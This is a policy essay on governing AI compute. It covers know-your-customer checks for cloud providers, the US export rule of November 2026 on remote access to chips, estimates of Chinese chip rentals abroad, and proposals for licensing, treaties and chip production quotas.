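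Heim and Egan's case for waiting is vulnerable to this problem. They expected American companies to reach each new generation of models first, so the government could discover new dangers and then quickly cut off customers from countries of concern. Those customers couldn't train more models after the cutoff, but they would keep any model they had already trained and downloaded. The provider can avoid this by refusing the customer at the start, or by keeping the weights in the data center until it has finished its checks.

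#### Telling training from other work

Enforcing a limit on training runs also requires the provider to know what the customer is doing. A company that rents 50,000 H100s might be training a model or running a chatbot, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look.

Heim and Egan list signs that a provider could use without reading the customer's data. During training, thousands of chips in one cluster exchange large amounts of data with each other but send little to the outside world. A chatbot sends a constant flow of replies to many different addresses, and its traffic often drops at night.

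A customer might try to fake these patterns to disguise training as something else. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points to a physical clue that is hard to hide. In training, the chips first calculate an answer and then work backward through the model to find how to adjust its weights. The backward step uses more energy because it takes about twice as many operations as the forward step.

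None of this matters if the law limits how many chips a customer may use, whatever the purpose, because the provider only has to count the chips.

### What happened in banking

US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, according to Egan and Heim, but customers also became more evasive. They split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports required for transactions above $10,000, a practice called structuring.

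Requirements to identify a company's real owner have a poor record too. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to collect identity documents. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents.

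Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules, or even the penalties for breaking them, did not make them more likely to comply. Firms were much less likely to ask for certified documents when the supposed customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules.

The US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures in its KYC procedures. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the fine as an example of how serious enforcement can be, but it also shows that a major bank was failing to do the checks almost four decades after the Bank of Boston penalty.

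Compute should be easier to police than company formation. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator could inspect all of them every year, which would be impossible with thousands of small incorporation firms. Very large customers are rare too, so officials could investigate each one directly, as Egan and Heim suggest.

Other weaknesses of the financial rules also apply to compute. A provider that refuses a customer for a large training run gives up hundreds of millions of dollars, so it has a strong reason not to ask difficult questions. It also has to rely on company documents from the kind of firm that Findley and colleagues tested. A customer that the five largest companies refuse can try a smaller one. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in the smuggling investigation, was itself a compute provider with many Chinese customers.

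### Ways around the checks

The simplest way to avoid a check on rented compute is to own the chips. Egan and Heim considered extending their scheme to companies that use their own data centers, but thought this would probably need new legal authority. These companies would then have to report on themselves, which is closer to domestic licensing than to KYC.

#### Several providers

A customer can also divide its work, as bank customers did with their deposits. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its compute across several others, or across several countries. If it splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly among ten providers, each provider counts only 10% of the threshold, so none reaches the 50% that triggers a warning.

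Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. Providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two companies which customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Sharing would have to start well below 50% of the threshold to catch a customer that divides its computing among ten providers. Providers would also need to compare beneficial owners, because the customer could use a different company name with each provider. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or new legislation.

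Heim and Egan also propose that providers report every six months how much compute they sell to each region. A sudden rise might reveal that customers were splitting their work, but a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports.

According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that regulators could detect training runs split across providers. Detection depends on each provider recognizing its share of the run as training, so a customer who can disguise the work might still avoid being detected.

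#### Hidden owners

The 25% ownership test is easy to avoid. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them is a beneficial owner by that test. The provider would have to discover that one of them controls the company, perhaps through a private agreement with the others. Checking where the money comes from may work better, since it is hard to invent a believable source for $350 million.

#### Providers outside the rule

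The 2024 proposal would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, and to resellers of their services. It would not have covered a Malaysian company with its own data center, even if every chip there was American. Heim and Egan warned that American providers might also transfer their overseas data centers to foreign companies to avoid the rules.

#### Customers who never rent chips

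Some users rent no chips and get a model's abilities by sending requests to another company's model. *Beyond Training* points out that KYC is much harder at this level, because the model's provider receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from software. If a company used such requests to distill a stronger model, they would look like ordinary chatbot traffic to the cloud provider, so the chatbot's owner would have to detect the distillation.

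### What KYC does in the five cases

KYC is most useful in case C, where a Chinese developer rents compute abroad. If the provider is American, an ownership check should reveal the Chinese parent company before the developer can use any chips. The provider then needs a legal reason to refuse, which the 2024 proposal gave it only if Commerce had barred that customer. If a Malaysian company owns the data center, the check happens only if Malaysia requires it or the United States makes it a condition of supplying the chips.

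Export controls can keep a state with no advanced chip factory (case A) from buying 32,500 H100s, and KYC rules can keep it from renting them. The KYC rules work only if every country with large data centers has them, and the state may conceal its identity by renting through a private company. The rules also don't affect chips the state has already smuggled in, because no foreign provider controls those chips.

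China (case B) has its own chips and its own cloud companies, which answer to the Chinese government. Foreign KYC rules could limit how much compute it adds by renting, but would not affect the chips it already has.

The 2024 proposal would have exempted an American laboratory (case D) if all its owners were American. Egan and Heim's scheme would cover the laboratory when it rents compute, but checking its identity would add little, since Amazon already knows who Anthropic is. The check would matter only if the government set conditions that the laboratory had to meet. Even then, the provider might be a business partner that wanted the run to go ahead, and Google is both the provider and the developer.

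The small group in case E would go unnoticed because renting 100 H100s for 90 days uses 216,000 chip-hours, about 0.3% of the threshold. This would cost about $1.1 million at $5 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute. A threshold low enough to include this group would also include many ordinary businesses, and the provider would still have to work out which customers were dangerous.

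## Renting across borders and the US rule of November 2026

A company barred from importing an AI chip can often rent the same chip in another country. Tan (2026) gives several examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Such deals were legal at the time and did not require any chips to enter China.

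A B200 supplies about 2.5 times as much compute as an H100, so the chips in Tencent's deal were equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. At 40% utilization, Tencent's chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 78 days, while INF Tech's would need about 17 months. INF Tech therefore had more than a sixth of the compute needed to complete that run in 90 days. Tan writes that INF Tech had enough compute to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one, which is true for the very largest runs but not for a run of this size.

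These are examples of case C, in which a company from a restricted country rents compute abroad. A control on shipments could work perfectly and still not affect such rentals.

### How much compute Chinese companies rented

The best estimates put the total at around a million H100-equivalents before the US changed its rules in November 2026.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents rented | Range |
|---|---|---|
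| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King, May 2026 | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| IFP, October 2026 | About 1 million by the end of 2026 | None reported |

ChinaTalk added up known projects, the most important being a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. It gave each project a range of possible sizes and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. The total was larger than its estimate for any other source of Chinese compute, including China's own chip production.

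King (2026) estimated upper and lower limits in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted chips that their owners don't rent out, sales to China and the compute used by leading American developers, which left about 9 million that Chinese companies could in theory have rented. The lower limit comes from deals that journalists had reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

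IFP estimated that Chinese companies rented about 24% of their compute abroad, according to a Korean news report, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). IFP expected this rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if nothing changed, which would have supplied over 40% of the growth in China's compute that year.

All of these figures could be far off, because cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would disclose the amount.

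A million H100-equivalents could support about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, if customers could get the chips in large enough blocks. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency (the delay before a signal arrives). Latency would make it harder to combine chips in several countries, but it matters much less for a run inside one data center, where the chips mostly exchange data with each other. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training their newest language models in Southeast Asia in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

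### Why US law did not cover these rentals

US export law deals with the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this view in 2014 (see the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia never received them, so there was no export to China.

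BIS could still act indirectly, by licensing a shipment of chips to a foreign data center on the condition that the data center not rent them to Chinese companies. Tan writes that BIS had not historically used this power. It would also have been little help in Malaysia, where most buyers didn't need a license.

There were arguments for leaving the gap open. Tan notes that American companies earned money from the rentals and that US intelligence agencies might learn something about Chinese AI from the cloud companies. The government could also threaten to cut off access later, although it could use that threat only once.

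On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that the license requirement for companies from restricted countries also covers their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). The end of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about this. But a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could still rent chips from an unrelated Malaysian company.

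By August, BIS was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The review followed the release of Moonshot's model Kimi K3.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access to controlled chips. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers, and those that broke the rules could face civil or criminal penalties.

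The Act would also cover data centers in the United States, where BIS has little power over rentals because a sale of chips from one American company to another is not an export. Tan warns that a rule covering only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. The Act would give BIS the authority to restrict rentals but would not require it to do so.

The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which the Senate was considering in July 2026. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse if it does not become law by January 3, 2027.

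### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for the Act. It took effect on November 19. Because it is an interim final rule, it applies immediately, while the public can still comment on it until January 19, 2027.

The rule controls how foreign data centers use American chips, without changing the definition of an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to a company from a restricted country. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve large rentals.

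#### Knowledge and ownership

US export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and a seller who deliberately avoids the facts can still be found to have known them. The rule also directs data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

The rule uses the same headquarters test as the existing controls on shipments, so it covers a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. It also applies to indirect access, so a Malaysian company can't rent chips and sublet them to ByteDance.

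#### The limit

Compute counts as "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP. The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't split a Chinese customer's cluster between two connected buildings and count each separately.

#### Changes of use

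Suppose a Thai company bought 2,000 H100s last year for a local bank. If the bank leaves and a Chinese developer wants to rent all of them, the Thai company now needs a US license, even though the chips don't move. BIS can require this because US export law also covers transfers within a foreign country, including changes in what an item is used for.

The duty applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign server, because US export law's usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

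Data centers that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

#### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement for data centers doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

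The exemption could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, which created TikTok, needs a lot of compute for recommendations and also develops language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. The earlier methods of telling training from chatbot traffic would not reveal which job the chips were doing, because developers train recommender systems too.

#### Five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. An earlier draft reportedly also included Norway and South Africa (황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*).

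Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). But an American company in Malaysia still needs a license to rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer.

The two license requirements combine as follows.

| Data center | Main customer | License needed? |
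|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor | Malaysian bank | Yes, because the chips go to Malaysia |
| American company in Johor | American developer | No, but the exporter must file reports |
| American company in Johor | Chinese developer using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Norwegian company in Oslo | Chinese developer using 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| Norwegian company in Oslo | Chinese developer using 500 H100s | No |
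| American company in Virginia | Chinese developer using 2,000 H100s | No, because nothing is exported |

The rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturing. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers, which need a license, unless they have good evidence otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a license requirement. BIS wants to keep those countries' companies from using factories elsewhere to make AI chips, as Huawei did with TSMC.

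### What a customer can do below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For Nvidia's faster GB300, the limit is about 300 chips, or a little over four racks of 72.

A Chinese developer that rented 760 H100s for 90 days could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 13 months, and one of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia was more than seven times the limit.

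So the rule prevents the largest training runs at a single data center unless BIS grants a license. It still allows smaller projects, such as adapting an existing model or distilling a stronger one. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then in a little more than two years 760 H100s will be able to do in 90 days what now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. If they improve threefold a year, reaching that point will take about three and a half years.

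The limit also does little to stop a company from running its models abroad. A chatbot company can put separate copies of a model in many data centers, since the copies don't need to exchange data. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, reports that Chinese developers may move training to China and use foreign data centers to answer users.

#### Several unlinked providers

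The limit applies to data centers, not to a customer's total. A Chinese developer could therefore rent just under 760 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. Five such contracts would be enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 43 for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer would have to use distributed training, and BIS might argue that a shared training run counts as linking the data centers. But each provider would see only its own part of the work, and it needs a license only if it knows about the rest.

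The developer could easily arrange five contracts, but 43 would be much harder because it would have to negotiate with dozens of companies, some of which might talk to each other or to BIS, and keep a complicated run going across all of them. BIS would also see some of the chips arrive, because most shipments to the five added countries now need a license whatever their size. But to detect the five contracts, BIS would need something like Egan and Heim's proposal that providers share information about their large customers.

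### A border control that relies on KYC

When Nvidia sells chips to a Malaysian data center, it can find out who owns the data center but not who will rent the chips next year. It has to ask the data center, which has to identify its customers and their owners, as it would under KYC rules. The November rule is legally an export control, but for rented compute it works only if the data center carries out KYC checks.

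Michelle Nie, a supporter of controls on remote access at the Center for a New American Security, had already argued in July that the Remote Access Security Act could succeed only with an effective KYC system, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). Nie cited Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. Reuters journalists discovered this only because they read Chinese procurement documents.

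Whether the rule's license requirement or its KYC check prevents accumulation depends on where the chips are. If they are still in a warehouse in Taiwan, BIS can refuse the license, and neither the data center nor its Chinese customer gets them. BIS learns from the KYC check why it should refuse, but the refusal is an ordinary export control.

If the chips are already in Malaysia, BIS cannot take them back or switch them off. Only the data center company in Johor can keep the Chinese developer from using them, by turning it away. The US license requirement gives the company a legal reason to do this, which the KYC rule proposed in January 2024 mostly did not.

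The threat to withhold future chips makes the company more likely to comply. Renting 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer at $5 per chip-hour would bring in about $219 million a year, so a provider has a strong reason to keep the customer. But world AI capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. A provider that could buy no new chips for one year would lose about 70% of its market share, and its existing chips would age.

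That threat works best on companies that want to expand. A provider with a full data center, a five-year contract and no plans to buy more chips has much less to lose. The threat would also weaken if providers could buy good Chinese chips instead, though Tan notes that China currently has very few to export.

BIS is making a similar threat to governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter license requirements for their chips. Malaysia has already told its data centers to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

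This undermines Al Ramiah and colleagues' contrast between border controls and internal governance. In case C, a control that applied only to goods crossing the border would not cover the rental, and a KYC rule that applied only in the United States would not cover the Malaysian provider. The United States can regulate that provider because the provider needs American chips.

Nvidia had tried a private version of the same idea shortly before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was requiring its partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. The new rule's limit is far stricter because it is a fixed amount.

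### The first weeks

On November 12, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more chips abroad before Washington tightened the restrictions. Any large contracts they signed before then will still need a license by February 17.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers had delayed or canceled by early December. The total combines delays and cancellations, and a delayed contract could still go ahead if BIS grants a license.

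The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

Chinese developers are also showing early signs of trouble. Moonshot expects to need more than a year between major models if it loses its foreign compute, instead of six months. Z.AI was having difficulty with a model it had planned to release in November. These reports suggest rented chips mattered a great deal, although developers might exaggerate their difficulties to get help from Beijing.

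IFP projected that China would have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from 4.6 million a year earlier. If the rule stopped rentals from growing but left the existing ones in place, China would have about 7 million, a delay of roughly four months. If it ended all rentals, China would have about 6 million, a delay of about seven months. The effect would be smaller if BIS granted many licenses or if Chinese companies smuggled or made more chips to replace the rented ones.

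### Disputes over the rule

#### Past deployments

The rule also contains statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Data center operators could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, in which BIS said that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. According to the Wiley alert, the new rule narrows that position without completely overturning it. If BIS tried to punish a company for a rental that ended before November, it might have to defend its change of position in court.

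The way the government wrote the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

#### The burden on other countries

Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion, according to Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built, but this is one person's guess. Others in the industry expected data centers with a wider range of customers to suffer less.

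Some data center operators depend heavily on one customer. DayOne, based in Singapore, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, according to 황. In October it secured about $3.7 billion in additional financing to expand in Johor, and it would still have to repay its lenders if that customer left.

Tan warned in May that controls on cloud computing would extend American authority over data centers in other countries and cost those countries business. Some might then turn to Chinese chips, although a shortage of those chips leaves Southeast Asian data centers little choice for now. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese subsidiaries.

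#### Enforcement

Tan expects cloud companies to do most of the customer checks, because Government Accountability Office reviews show that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips.

BIS plans to have 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from 8 in 2025, and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress provides the money. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers. The officers could visit the largest ones, but they could not learn who was using the chips by counting them. They would need the customer records, and each data center's owner decides how carefully to keep those.

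## Domestic licensing and build-up inside the exporting country

US export controls do not stop an American laboratory (case D) from accumulating chips at home. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute. Based on Stanford HAI's world total, that share would be about 12.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for almost 380 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

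The five AI data centers with the most compute are all American. The table uses Epoch AI's capacity estimates to show how long each site would take to complete one such run at 40% utilization.

| Data center | Owner | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2.9 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 3.6 days |
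| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 3.8 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 3.8 days |

Together these sites have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than IFP expected all of China to have at the end of 2026. A company can divide a site among many jobs, and the estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But Colossus 2 has 45 times the compute of the 32,500-chip cluster in the example, so an error of that size would make little difference. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, due for completion in 2028, should have almost twice Colossus 2's current power.

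### Where the withheld chips go

Export controls may add to this build-up. TSMC can make only so many chips, so when the US government blocks a sale to China, the factory capacity can go to another customer. The H200 rule reflects this limit by requiring that sales to China not delay American orders. IFP thought the rule could allow Nvidia to export a million chips. If Nvidia used that capacity for other customers instead, and American buyers took 78% of the output, as they did in early 2026, they would gain about 780,000 H100-equivalents, or half the compute of Colossus 2. The actual effect so far is much smaller because China has bought few H200s.

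Most of the chips in American data centers came from Taiwan, and neither government restricts that trade. Taiwan could in theory, but it relies on the United States for weapons and on American companies for most of its AI chip orders. TSMC has also begun making AI chips in Arizona, and any that it both makes and packages there for American buyers would not cross a border.

### Four kinds of license

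A government that wanted to limit case D could require a license to own chips, build a data center, train a model or release one. These licenses differ in how much the company has already built or acquired when the government can refuse.

| License | Refusal comes before | What the company has by then |
|---|---|---|
| To own chips | Delivery | Money |
| To build a data center | Construction | A site and plans |
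| To train a model | The training run | The chips |
| To release a model | Public use | The chips and the model |

A license to own chips can block a sale as early as an export license can, contrary to what Al Ramiah and colleagues imply. If a company in Texas orders 32,500 H100s and the regulator refuses the license, Nvidia can't legally deliver them, just as it couldn't deliver the same order to Thailand without an export license.

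Requiring a license to build can let regulators intervene even earlier. A regulator could reject a data center due to open in 2028, or limit its size, before its chips are made, whereas an export official usually sees an order when the chips are nearly ready to ship. American data centers already need local planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, so officials would be adding a new reason for refusal to an existing process.

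A building license is less exact, though, because it would probably limit power rather than compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 gets about 50% more compute per megawatt than New Carlisle. The owner of a licensed building could also replace old chips with faster ones without asking for more power.

Licenses to own or build apply to the owner, who is often not the user. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns. If SpaceX had a license for the chips, Anthropic could rent them without one, unless the law also required a license to train or limited how much compute a customer could use.

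A license to train a model comes too late to prevent chips from accumulating, but it can still prevent a dangerous training run. To enforce it, the government has to detect unlicensed runs. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only when the operator was not trying to hide it. Even at 95% accuracy, a regulator that checked 1,000 clusters would misjudge about 50 of them. A license to release a model comes later still, when the company can already use the model internally and a thief can already steal it.

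The big disadvantage of an ownership license today is that so many chips have already been sold. A law that covered only new purchases would miss the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents that American companies already own. The government could instead require existing owners to apply for a license, and it could buy the chips of those it refused. At the H100's release price, 12 million H100s would cost about $400 billion, although newer chips are cheaper for the same compute.

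### Proposals for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal. It recommended safety standards for the most capable models, requirements for developers to register and report to regulators, and ways to enforce the standards. One option was to require a license to deploy such models widely, and perhaps to develop them. Developers would get the license by meeting the standards, so a company that met them could have accumulated as much compute as it liked.

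Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way for governments to check how companies used their chips. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights of the model being trained, and the data center's owner would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and test whether the two records matched. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a secret cluster. This system would help enforce a training license, but it would detect most violations only after the chips were in use.

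#### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. Its domestic rules cover both chips and training:

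- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.
- Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.
- Nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
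- Larger runs would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The chip limit follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 uses 8-bit arithmetic, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and achieves 50% utilization. Sixteen of them then perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that speed, an unmonitored cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own enough to break the rule by accident.

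Better algorithms would undermine this limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the same 16 chips could three years from now match a capability that now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues call this ban "normally a bad idea" but think the agreement would fail without it.

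Under the draft, moving chips from Texas to Ohio would need the same approval as moving them from Taiwan to Texas. Export controls would remain, but mainly against countries that had not joined. Large data centers could usually stay where they were, under inspection, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

The largest chip clusters would be the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They acknowledge that no government is currently willing to sign such an agreement.

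#### Production quotas

A government can also limit how many chips a factory makes, before anyone owns them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chip-producing countries agree on quotas and divide them among their manufacturers. A company would need a license to make more than a set number of high-performance chips. The company would record each batch of silicon wafers in a tamper-proof log, and inspectors would compare the log with the factory's output and shipping data.

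They cite two American precedents. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, based on how much legitimate users are likely to need. Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the government paid farmers to grow less.

A quota on new chips limits the world's total compute, which licenses for individual buyers don't do. World capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that rate, 17.1 million H100-equivalents would become about 56 million in a year without a quota, while a quota of 17.1 million new H100-equivalents would hold the total to about 34 million. But the quota wouldn't stop any particular buyer, so one company could still buy 32,500 of the new chips.

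A quota would also make chips scarcer and raise their price, so they would go to whoever could pay most. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is already growing faster than the world's total. Without a limit on each buyer, a quota might slow these companies less than everyone else.

The quota would have to bind TSMC, so it would depend on Taiwan. It would also need China, which Al Ramiah and colleagues do not include in their examples of producers. If TSMC alone made fewer chips, Huawei could sell its own more easily.

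### What the law required in late 2026

The main American and European laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose what they are doing, but none requires permission to accumulate compute or train a model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to start training, but the Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

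California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Judging from Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below the law's threshold.

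New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state would have had to sue if it disagreed.

Federal Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. In August, five Democratic senators complained that decisions under this arrangement were unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

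#### Senator Warner's bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had proposed a compulsory system in July. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a package of bills on subjects ranging from AI agents to doctoral training. Two of the bills are relevant to accumulation.

The Secure AI Development Act, S.5061, would require developers of the most capable models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, hand over the weights and the software needed to run it, and enter it in a public register. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the NSA would only offer guidance, and the developer could release the model without the government's approval, even if the NSA found a danger or had not finished testing.

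A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. That minimum comes to about $9 million a quarter, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

S.5061 has no compute threshold. It would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose the tests and could apply them only to models that had already been trained.

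The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, would apply to data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more. The 32,500 H100s in the example draw over 30 megawatts, so the bill would cover their data center. Its operator would have to report expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. This would give the government advance notice of a large cluster, but no authority to block it.

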